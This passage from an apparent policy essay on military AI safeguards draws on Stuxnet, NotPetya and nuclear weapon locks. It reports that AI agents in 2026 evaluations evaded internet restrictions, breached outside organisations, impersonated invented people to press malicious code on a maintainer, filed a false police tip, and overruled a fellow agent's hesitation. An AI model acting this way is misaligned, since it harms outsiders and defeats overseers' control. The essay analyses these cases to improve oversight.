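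Removing all of the defenders' friction would still be a mistake. Lohn suggests that officials could approve a product line once and let new versions in automatically, which would save a lot of time but could admit the next faulty update everywhere at once. Defenders could install each new version on a few machines first and wait a few hours for problems. Officials could also delegate decisions based on how much damage a mistake would do. If an agent disconnects an office laptop by mistake, someone loses an afternoon's work, so the agent may not need to ask first. But someone who understands the change should approve it before an agent alters the settings on a network that soldiers depend on in combat.

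## What has gone wrong when software acted online without adequate checks?

Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread far beyond their targets, but only NotPetya did great damage there. Stuxnet infected computers in 150 countries, according to CNAS, more than twice as many as Maschmeyer counts for NotPetya. But NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide, while Stuxnet did very little outside Iran.

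### Stuxnet and NotPetya

CNAS attributes the difference to safeguards inside Stuxnet. The destructive part of the code ran only when it found the specific industrial equipment used at the Iranian plant, and the program was set to expire in June 2012. Owners of other infected computers had to remove it, but their machines kept working. NotPetya had no such limits and scrambled the data on the computers it infected, usually beyond recovery.

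Outsiders know little about how either government planned its attack. The United States and Israel have never officially acknowledged Stuxnet. David Sanger of The New York Times, relying on unnamed officials, reported in 2012 that President George W. Bush had started the programme and Obama had continued it. When the code escaped from the plant in 2010, Obama asked his advisers whether to stop and decided to continue. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cyber security, said the limits in the code looked to him like the work of Washington lawyers, but he was guessing, and nobody has published a legal review.

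Even less is known about NotPetya. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over it and other attacks, but no public evidence shows what their superiors approved or whether a lawyer saw the plan.

The difference between Stuxnet and NotPetya probably has more to do with intent than with process. Stuxnet's makers wanted to damage one plant without being noticed, so they would have had good reason, even without legal review, to keep the code from breaking machines elsewhere. NotPetya's makers wanted to disrupt a whole country. A few months later the same group released BadRabbit, whose damage was reversible, so the group knew how to build in limits when it wanted them.

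Inadequate checks may still explain part of the damage. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, which its makers presumably didn't want, and more testing might have revealed that risk. Stuxnet escaped even though its makers had tested it on a replica and two presidents had followed the programme. Its built-in limits then protected bystanders from a mistake that planning had not prevented. If lawyers did ask for those limits, their review was the most useful kind of screening because it changed the weapon itself.

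### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking skill. OpenAI had not intended any attack. The models were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure what the models could do. It had not authorized live internet access, but the models got past the restrictions meant to prevent it.

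OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant the team's observations were. According to the company's technical report, a monitoring tool also raised an alert on June 27 and staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call responders advised staff that they didn't need to stop it.

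By July 4, the agents had overloaded an internal service and knocked it offline. OpenAI repaired the service, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on July 7. The agents regained internet access the next day. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A separate alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to the agents, and on July 20 the staff realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

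OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI has improved the software since July using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

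OpenAI paused some training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It is also writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Staff are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was false. Under that rule, the responders on June 27 would have had to justify letting the test continue. Hegseth's strategy instead put the burden of justification on officials who hold back data or don't use AI.

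### The AISI tests

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access to see what models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It also had the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

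In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, although it says several cases came close.

The activity began on July 25. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it happened. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted others affected before publishing its report on August 4. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detection after an incident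 "will not be enough".

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Lohn's idea of approving a product line once and then admitting new versions automatically could fail in the same way, because the original approval may have been given to a much less capable product.

The institute now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It will also check that its challenges are solvable, because faulty instructions in some of the July runs led the agent to believe it had to go outside the test to succeed. Faulty instructions can't fully explain the misbehavior, though, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*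 (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions.

### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found break-ins that had gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models entered the systems of three real organizations. One break-in exposed several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude published a malicious program on a site, and it ran on 15 real computers in about an hour before the site's security system removed it.

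Irregular, the company that tested GPT-6 Astra, had built these challenges. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither knew. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began the review, and notified the organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

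The search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In the spring, before any of this came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The company had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. It now has software that can block an agent's escape attempt and alert a person, and it asks outside testers to verify before each test that the environment is sealed.

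### The false police tip

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the agent reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic had authorized the model's browsing and had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Staff discovered the false homicide tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system had flagged the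 tip as spam, so no detective followed it up.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on an outside server or reached data meant for paying users. Some cases involved American government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

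Few people would have considered this task a dangerous test. Reviewers who scrutinize only hacking tools would probably have let it through, much as reviewers of autonomous weapons can let through a program that recommends targets.

The incidents differed widely in how long staff took to recognize what had happened.

| Incident | Internet access | Began | Staff recognized it | Affected outsiders told |
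|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Forbidden | Break-in on July 11 | July 20 | July 20, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself |
| AISI tests | Allowed | July 25 | July 28 | By August 4 |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Left open by mistake | January, for the earliest of four | July 24 for three, August for the fourth | From July 27 |
| Police tip | Allowed | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 or 8 |

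### Which protections were missing?

In most of these cases, the harm came from the tests themselves, which were meant to reveal faults before they hurt anyone. This complicates the case for longer testing. In the earlier invented example, testing was harmless and waiting did 0.5 units of harm a month, so about 6.2 months of testing were worthwhile. If testing also did 0.5 units of harm a month, only about 3.1 months would be worthwhile. Sealing off the tests properly would make the longer period worthwhile again.

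OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first sighting of the agents' messages and the break-in at Hugging Face, but the people who could have acted didn't understand what their colleagues had seen. Waiting longer would not have helped. Anthropic made better use of a pause in April, when it froze changes to its models' training tasks for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks and put those tasks back only after fixing them. But the freeze didn't cover evaluations, where the break-ins happened.

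These agents worked through long tasks without a person approving each step, so nobody inside the organizations had a routine chance to refuse. The refusals came mostly from outside. A volunteer rejected the malicious code, and automated filters caught the published program and the police tip. The volunteer could refuse easily and safely because the project could carry on without the new code.

Anthropic's newest model in the July review stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but an older one reached the same conclusion and continued. At OpenAI, some agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, but the others continued. One agent hesitated because the action seemed unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent told it to. An agent's refusal is weak protection if another agent can overrule it or do the work instead.

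AISI's test was small, but one agent could still contact strangers anywhere on the internet. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries between tests that were meant to be separate, and an agent at AISI left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used. A trial of a hundred copies can't be treated as a hundred independent trials if the copies can communicate.

Small trials can also miss the problem. Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were bad, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 independent runs would have about a 4 percent chance of including at least one. The rate of bad runs with an open connection may be much higher, because many of the runs Anthropic reviewed may have had no route to the internet. AISI, which opened the connection on purpose and set very hard tasks, had trouble in about one run in twelve.

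**Clear responsibility.** AISI stopped its runs quickly after an alert, probably because it ran the test, watched the network and could switch everything off itself. At OpenAI, one team had the early evidence and other people led the response. Anthropic and Irregular each failed to check a connection that both believed was closed. Sagan describes a similar danger, in which guards leave the work to one another, but a misunderstanding is enough to explain what happened between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic now says it will approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible.

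Anthropic also blames its models' behaviour, including their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task, so better institutions wouldn't have removed every cause. In a similar test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public models could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so part of the remedy may be cheap and quick to apply.

### If the agent belonged to a government

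Laboratories and testers ran all of these agents and reported little damage. The tests also made misbehavior more likely, since most of the agents had orders to break into something and some of their tasks were impossible. An army that uses AI to schedule truck repairs shouldn't expect one run in twelve to go wrong. An offensive cyber unit is closer to the test conditions, because it too would want a persistent agent without filters against hacking. But it might also have lawyers and target lists to limit what the agent does, and the Army's Task Force Lexington starts its agents with tight permissions.

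Misattribution has already happened without AI. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. In the Hugging Face case, the victim said in its first announcement that it didn't yet know which model had attacked it (Willison, 2026). OpenAI didn't know either. This suggests that a government could sincerely deny an attack that its own agent had carried out, and that its rival would have little reason to believe it.

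The danger of escalation is more speculative, because no AI agent's unintended action is known to have led one state to retaliate against another. NotPetya did $10 billion of damage worldwide, and the United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges rather than force, which is some evidence against the worst fears. States might show less restraint during a military crisis, especially if an agent entered a system that controls missiles or warns of an attack. An accused government might also have only hours to find out whether the accusation was true, whereas OpenAI needed nine days to connect its agents to the break-in.

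Secrecy could make both problems worse. Hugging Face's openness helped OpenAI connect the two investigations, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. But companies don't always come forward. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, responded to Anthropic's October report by calling for independent verification, since the public otherwise depends on what companies choose to reveal.

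A cyber command would have stronger reasons to stay silent. If its agent broke into the wrong hospital in a rival country, warning the hospital could expose the operation and its methods. This is an inference, but secrecy has already made one attack worse. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw in Microsoft's software that the National Security Agency had exploited for more than five years, according to The Washington Post. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of its hacking tool, and many computers still lacked the patch when NotPetya began to spread.

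## Can deliberate safeguards replace accidental friction?

The United States once lost some useful friction on its nuclear weapons and had to design a replacement. In its early atomic bombs, the nuclear material sat in a separate capsule that someone had to insert before the bomb could work. This made the weapons slow to use, but also hard to use by mistake or without permission. In the late 1950s the weapons laboratories switched to sealed designs that needed no assembly, and the military spread them among bases in Europe, ready for use at short notice.

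### Locks on nuclear weapons

Some of those weapons were mounted on allies' aircraft. In December 1960, members of a congressional committee toured the European bases with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. By one account, they found a foreign pilot sitting in a loaded aircraft with only an 18-year-old American sentry to stop him. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

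The political scientist Feaver (1992), in *Guarding the Guardians*, called the underlying conflict the always/never problem. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. "Never" covers accidents, equipment failures, human mistakes and malice, according to Sandia National Laboratories' documentary *Always/Never*. The demands conflict because a lock that stops a rogue pilot also stops a loyal one whose code hasn't arrived.

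The lock began as a safety device. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, had invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. They wanted it for demolition charges, which can't use a flight sensor because they never fly. After the European tour, Agnew realized that the switch could also make a weapon useless to anyone without the code.

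President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to European allies until officials had plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. He ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those that American forces held, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The programme cost about $23 million, and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, expected installation to finish by August 1964.

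The armed services resisted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that any single device could improve both safety and readiness, and some officers thought civilians had forced hardware on them that might fail in a war. The services had the name changed from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", which sounded less like an order. Wiesner thought the simple hardware would not make the weapons less reliable, but he acknowledged that a weapon would be useless if headquarters couldn't send the code. He proposed letting any level of command hold the code. Commanders could then adjust the delay to the danger, because in a crisis headquarters could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would be as ready to act as before.

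Sandia delivered the first coded-lock kits for nuclear weapons about seven months after it got the money. Stevens credits this speed to Sandia's practice of building working hardware before anyone had formally asked for it. But in 1974, when Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus, the American defence secretary learned that many battlefield nuclear weapons still had no coded locks, and fitting them took two more years.

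Officials also postponed a decision about Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until they had a feasibility study, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The missiles eventually got an unlock code, but Blair (2015), a former launch officer, says that until 1977 it was eight zeros, which crews kept set on the panel. The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used such a code to enable or launch a missile. Blair's evidence seems stronger, because he quotes a 1973 manual in which the switches are normally set to zeros and says the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else.

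The Strategic Air Command introduced real codes to save money on crews. With fewer people, it had to let one crew member sleep during a shift, which meant relaxing the rule that two people must always watch each other. The new codes made up for the reduced supervision.

The locks show that a military can add a strong safeguard cheaply without disarming itself. But installing one can take 15 years, and its users can defeat it by setting the code to all zeros. Nobody knows how many unauthorized launches the locks prevented, if any. AI agents also pose a problem that Wiesner didn't face, because they can look for ways around their own safeguards, as OpenAI's models did when they got past the restrictions on their internet access.

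### What the proposals would restore

Most proposals for military AI would restore a protection that fast adoption removes. Few include an estimate of the delay they would cause, so the delays in this table are rough judgements.

| Proposal | Protection it restores | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| More testers, some acting as the enemy | Finding faults before use | Weeks or months for a new system, less for an update |
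| Minimum readiness standards | An official's grounds for refusing a tool | Days, if test results already exist |
| Anonymous fault reports | Users' ability to stop a bad tool | Minutes for each report, plus staff to investigate |
| Common confidence thresholds | A human check on doubtful cases | None for clear cases, minutes for others |
| Decision records | Learning from accidents | Almost none if software writes them |
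| Approved alternatives to public AI tools | Security checks on what soldiers use | Weeks for the first approval, after which units save time |
| Funded evaluation and training | Knowledge of where a tool fails | Hours or days for each user |
| Permissions that widen with experience | A small, reversible first deployment | Weeks before full use |
| Legal review, repeated after major changes | Refusal, and limits on how a tool may be used | Days or weeks each time |

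Adding testers can shorten the delay from testing. In the earlier invented example, testers found each remaining fault with probability 0.2 a month, so 2.6 of 10 faults remained after six months. If a second, equally good team works independently, the monthly probability that at least one team finds a given fault rises to 0.36, and 2.6 faults remain after only three months. Cutting testing staff, as Hegseth did, therefore means a military must either wait longer or accept more faults.

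Steckler wants some of the new testers to attack AI systems as an enemy would, by poisoning their training data and fooling their sensors. Ordinary trials are likely to miss faults that appear only when someone tries to cause them, as when jamming defeated Switchblade drones in Ukraine. He also wants minimum standards for how mature a system must be and how well it must work with other systems, but would let troops test cheap, simple systems in the field. A standard gives a junior official something to cite when a general wants a tool immediately, but it can also become a formality.

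Steckler proposes anonymous channels for complaints because the Army's pairing of Apaches and Shadows survived for years while officers reported success. Anonymity protects people who complain but makes it harder to ask them follow-up questions, and officials may still resent the complaint. When a Sandia engineer briefed officials on weaknesses in nuclear weapons, many thought there was already "enough safety", according to the National Security Archive, and some were indignant that the laboratories had exposed their own faults. The briefing did not affect deployments until years later.

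Somebody also has to check that a reported fault gets fixed. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. Stevens writes that Sandia had already designed a modification kit that would have made the bombs respond better to such an accident, but the Air Force hadn't finished installing it. Forty years later he still knew of no procedure for checking that military units installed such fixes on time. A reporting system for AI faults would need such a procedure, particularly if many units run different versions of the same software.

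Kreps suggests that the armed services and their allies agree on how to act on an AI system's confidence score. A high score could allow immediate action, a middling score would require a person to review the case, and a low score would require more information. NATO members now apply different thresholds, so one ally might fire while another with the same information waits. She would use exercises to find such differences, giving several units identical inputs and comparing what they do.

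This works only if the scores are accurate. Suppose a system assigns 95 percent confidence to each of 1,000 identifications. If that score is accurate, about 50 will be wrong, but if the system is right only 70 percent of the time, about 300 will be. With a common threshold, every ally would then make the same mistakes. Testers would need to check the scores against real outcomes, and again whenever the model changes.

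Kreps's decision records are easier to defend. Software would attach the time, model version, threshold and supporting evidence to each recommendation, so that investigators could later reconstruct what happened. The Pentagon now requires something similar of programmers. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction, effective September 8, under which developers must record which models and versions they used, and a person must approve AI-written changes to functions that affect security or safety. The department has therefore added some checks in the same year that it removed others. But the instruction covers software development, and a tool that recommends targets also needs to keep records while people are using it. Approved tools for everyday tasks would help too, since a public chatbot won't produce these records for a commander.

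Standards and records need trained people to apply them, and Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon has too few. They want training to correct both too much trust in a model and too little. A course that only warned soldiers about AI mistakes could worsen the problem of too little trust.

Widening an agent's permissions as it earns trust, as the Army's Task Force Lexington does, can be quick. If an agent's true rate of serious mistakes were one in 1,000, it would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 independent tasks without one. An agent that does 200 tasks a day could finish that many in 15 days. The tasks have to resemble the ones it will do with wider permissions, and each new model has to start again. If the model changed every month, the agent would spend half its time with restricted permissions.

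Legal review is harder to speed up. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its members to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons. With AI, the lawyers may approve one version and the unit may soon be running another. Repeating the whole review after every small update would waste time and encourage people to skip it. A better rule would be to repeat it when a change affects something the lawyers relied on, such as the error rate, the agent's tools or the kinds of target it may recommend. Testers could run the same scenarios on each version and send the lawyers only the differences in the results. The lawyers can't judge a risk that nobody has measured, so they would depend heavily on those testers.

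### An agent that defends a network

Suppose an army uses an AI agent to guard a network of 10,000 computers. The agent may disconnect a suspicious computer at once, but needs a person's approval to act on any network the army doesn't own. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an intruder takes over one computer, and the number under the intruder's control doubles every ten minutes. If the agent disconnects the first computer within a minute, the attack ends there. If it has to wait an hour for approval, the intruder will control 64 computers. At ten hours of repair work per computer, the wait adds 630 hours. If each mistaken disconnection interrupts a user for half an hour, letting the agent act immediately saves time overall unless it makes more than 1,260 mistakes for every real attack it stops. A person can review each disconnection afterwards and reconnect the computer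 if the agent was wrong.

This calculation doesn't apply to computers that carry radio messages for troops in combat. The army should list those in advance and have the agent call a person before disconnecting them.

It should also limit the agent to, say, 20 disconnections an hour without approval. Otherwise, a faulty update or an intruder who gained control of the agent could shut down the whole network. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, warns that hackers who break in with stolen passwords could target the military's AI systems.

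The limit could keep the agent from stopping a faster attack. If the infection doubled every minute, it would pass 20 computers in less than five minutes and reach all 10,000 in just over 13. An officer who took ten minutes to raise the limit would be too late. The commander could authorize the agent in advance to cut the links between buildings whenever an infection spreads that fast. People would lose their connections for a while, but most of the computers would survive.

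Waiting for approval usually does less damage when the agent would be acting outside the army's network. Suppose it traces an attack to a hacked server at a foreign hospital. Disabling the server could harm patients, and the hackers could move to another one. The agent can block all traffic from the hospital at the edge of the army's network while it waits, so an hour's delay does little damage. The approving officer can use that hour to find out who owns the server and what else runs on it.

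In some cases the hour does matter. The hackers might be copying stolen war plans to the hospital's server and plan to move them within 20 minutes. An on-call officer who can decide in 15 minutes might save the plans, but a request that goes through three headquarters would almost certainly come too late. In peacetime, missing some of these chances is probably better than letting an agent attack a foreign hospital on its own judgement. In a war, the government could approve attacks on particular enemy servers beforehand.

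The agent shouldn't have the passwords or network connection it would need to act outside the boundary, so that enforcement doesn't depend on instructions alone. An approval would release a key, much like the code for a nuclear weapon. The key would work on one target and expire after an hour. It would show that the agent has permission, but not that the agent will behave as intended. Sandia made a similar distinction by keeping its coded locks separate from the devices that prevent accidental explosions, with different hardware and design teams.

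### Would the safeguards last?

These steps can protect a country even if a rival skips them and may act faster as a result. The United States locked its weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the locks protected it from misuse by its own forces and allies whatever the Soviets did. An agent that cuts off its own army's radios harms that army even if the enemy's agents are worse. A rival's speed matters more when the side that acts first wins and waiting for approval takes up critical minutes. Approving a narrow set of actions beforehand then makes more sense than dropping the check. Steckler accepts full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile headed for a city, but would keep human judgement where an attack might harm civilians.

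Human approval can also become a formality. If an agent sends an officer 600 requests in an eight-hour shift, the officer has 48 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. The network-defence agent keeps the number low by asking only about protected machines, unusually large responses and actions outside its network. The officer also needs a source of evidence other than the agent's own summary. Commanders could test the officer by occasionally inserting fake requests that should be refused. If the officer approved most of them, the check wouldn't be working.

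A harder objection to answer is that leaders can waive the rules that bind them, as Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can. Even a statute may not be enough, because the law kept the Pentagon's testing office open while Hegseth cut most of its staff. Users can also defeat safeguards. Stevens describes a nuclear bomb with two devices to prevent accidental detonation, one of which needed a special signal that the ageing F-4 fighter couldn't send in flight. He argued that ground crews should send the signal at the last practical moment. Instead, the Air Force bypassed the device when it loaded the bombs, so aircraft stood on alert with only one of the protections.

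Congress could make the most important checks harder to waive by writing them into law and paying for the staff who perform them. It could also require a named official to sign each waiver, give it an expiry date and report it to the relevant committees. A determined administration could still get around some of these measures, but it would have to do so more openly.

Habit and culture are harder to abolish by memo than deliberate safeguards are, which is an advantage of the old friction. But they can also wear away without anyone deciding to end them. Blair says that missile crews slept on duty for years, in violation of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force ignored it. Habit also protects bad practices, as it did when the Bureau of Ordnance rejected continuous aiming.

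A formal safeguard may last longer if its users come to regard it as their own. After the nuclear locks reached Europe, Sandia sent engineers to work alongside the troops, fix problems and pass complaints back to the designers. Stevens thinks this eased some of the military's extreme resentment. A tester who spends a month with a unit and gets its complaints resolved could do the same for an AI tool.

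The nuclear locks give some support to the argument that soldiers will use tested tools more widely because they trust them. The services eventually accepted the locks partly because they let commanders spread weapons among more bases in a crisis without losing control of them. Steckler predicts that unready equipment will either go unused or endanger the people who use it, and both happened with Patriot in Iraq. A Ukrainian soldier, talking about failed drones, told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

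That argument fails for a fluent chatbot whose mistakes go unnoticed, because a check would slow its adoption. Kreps says her measures wouldn't slow adoption, which is plausible for automatic records but less so for human review of every middling score. The mistakes a check would catch have to justify making the chatbot's users wait.
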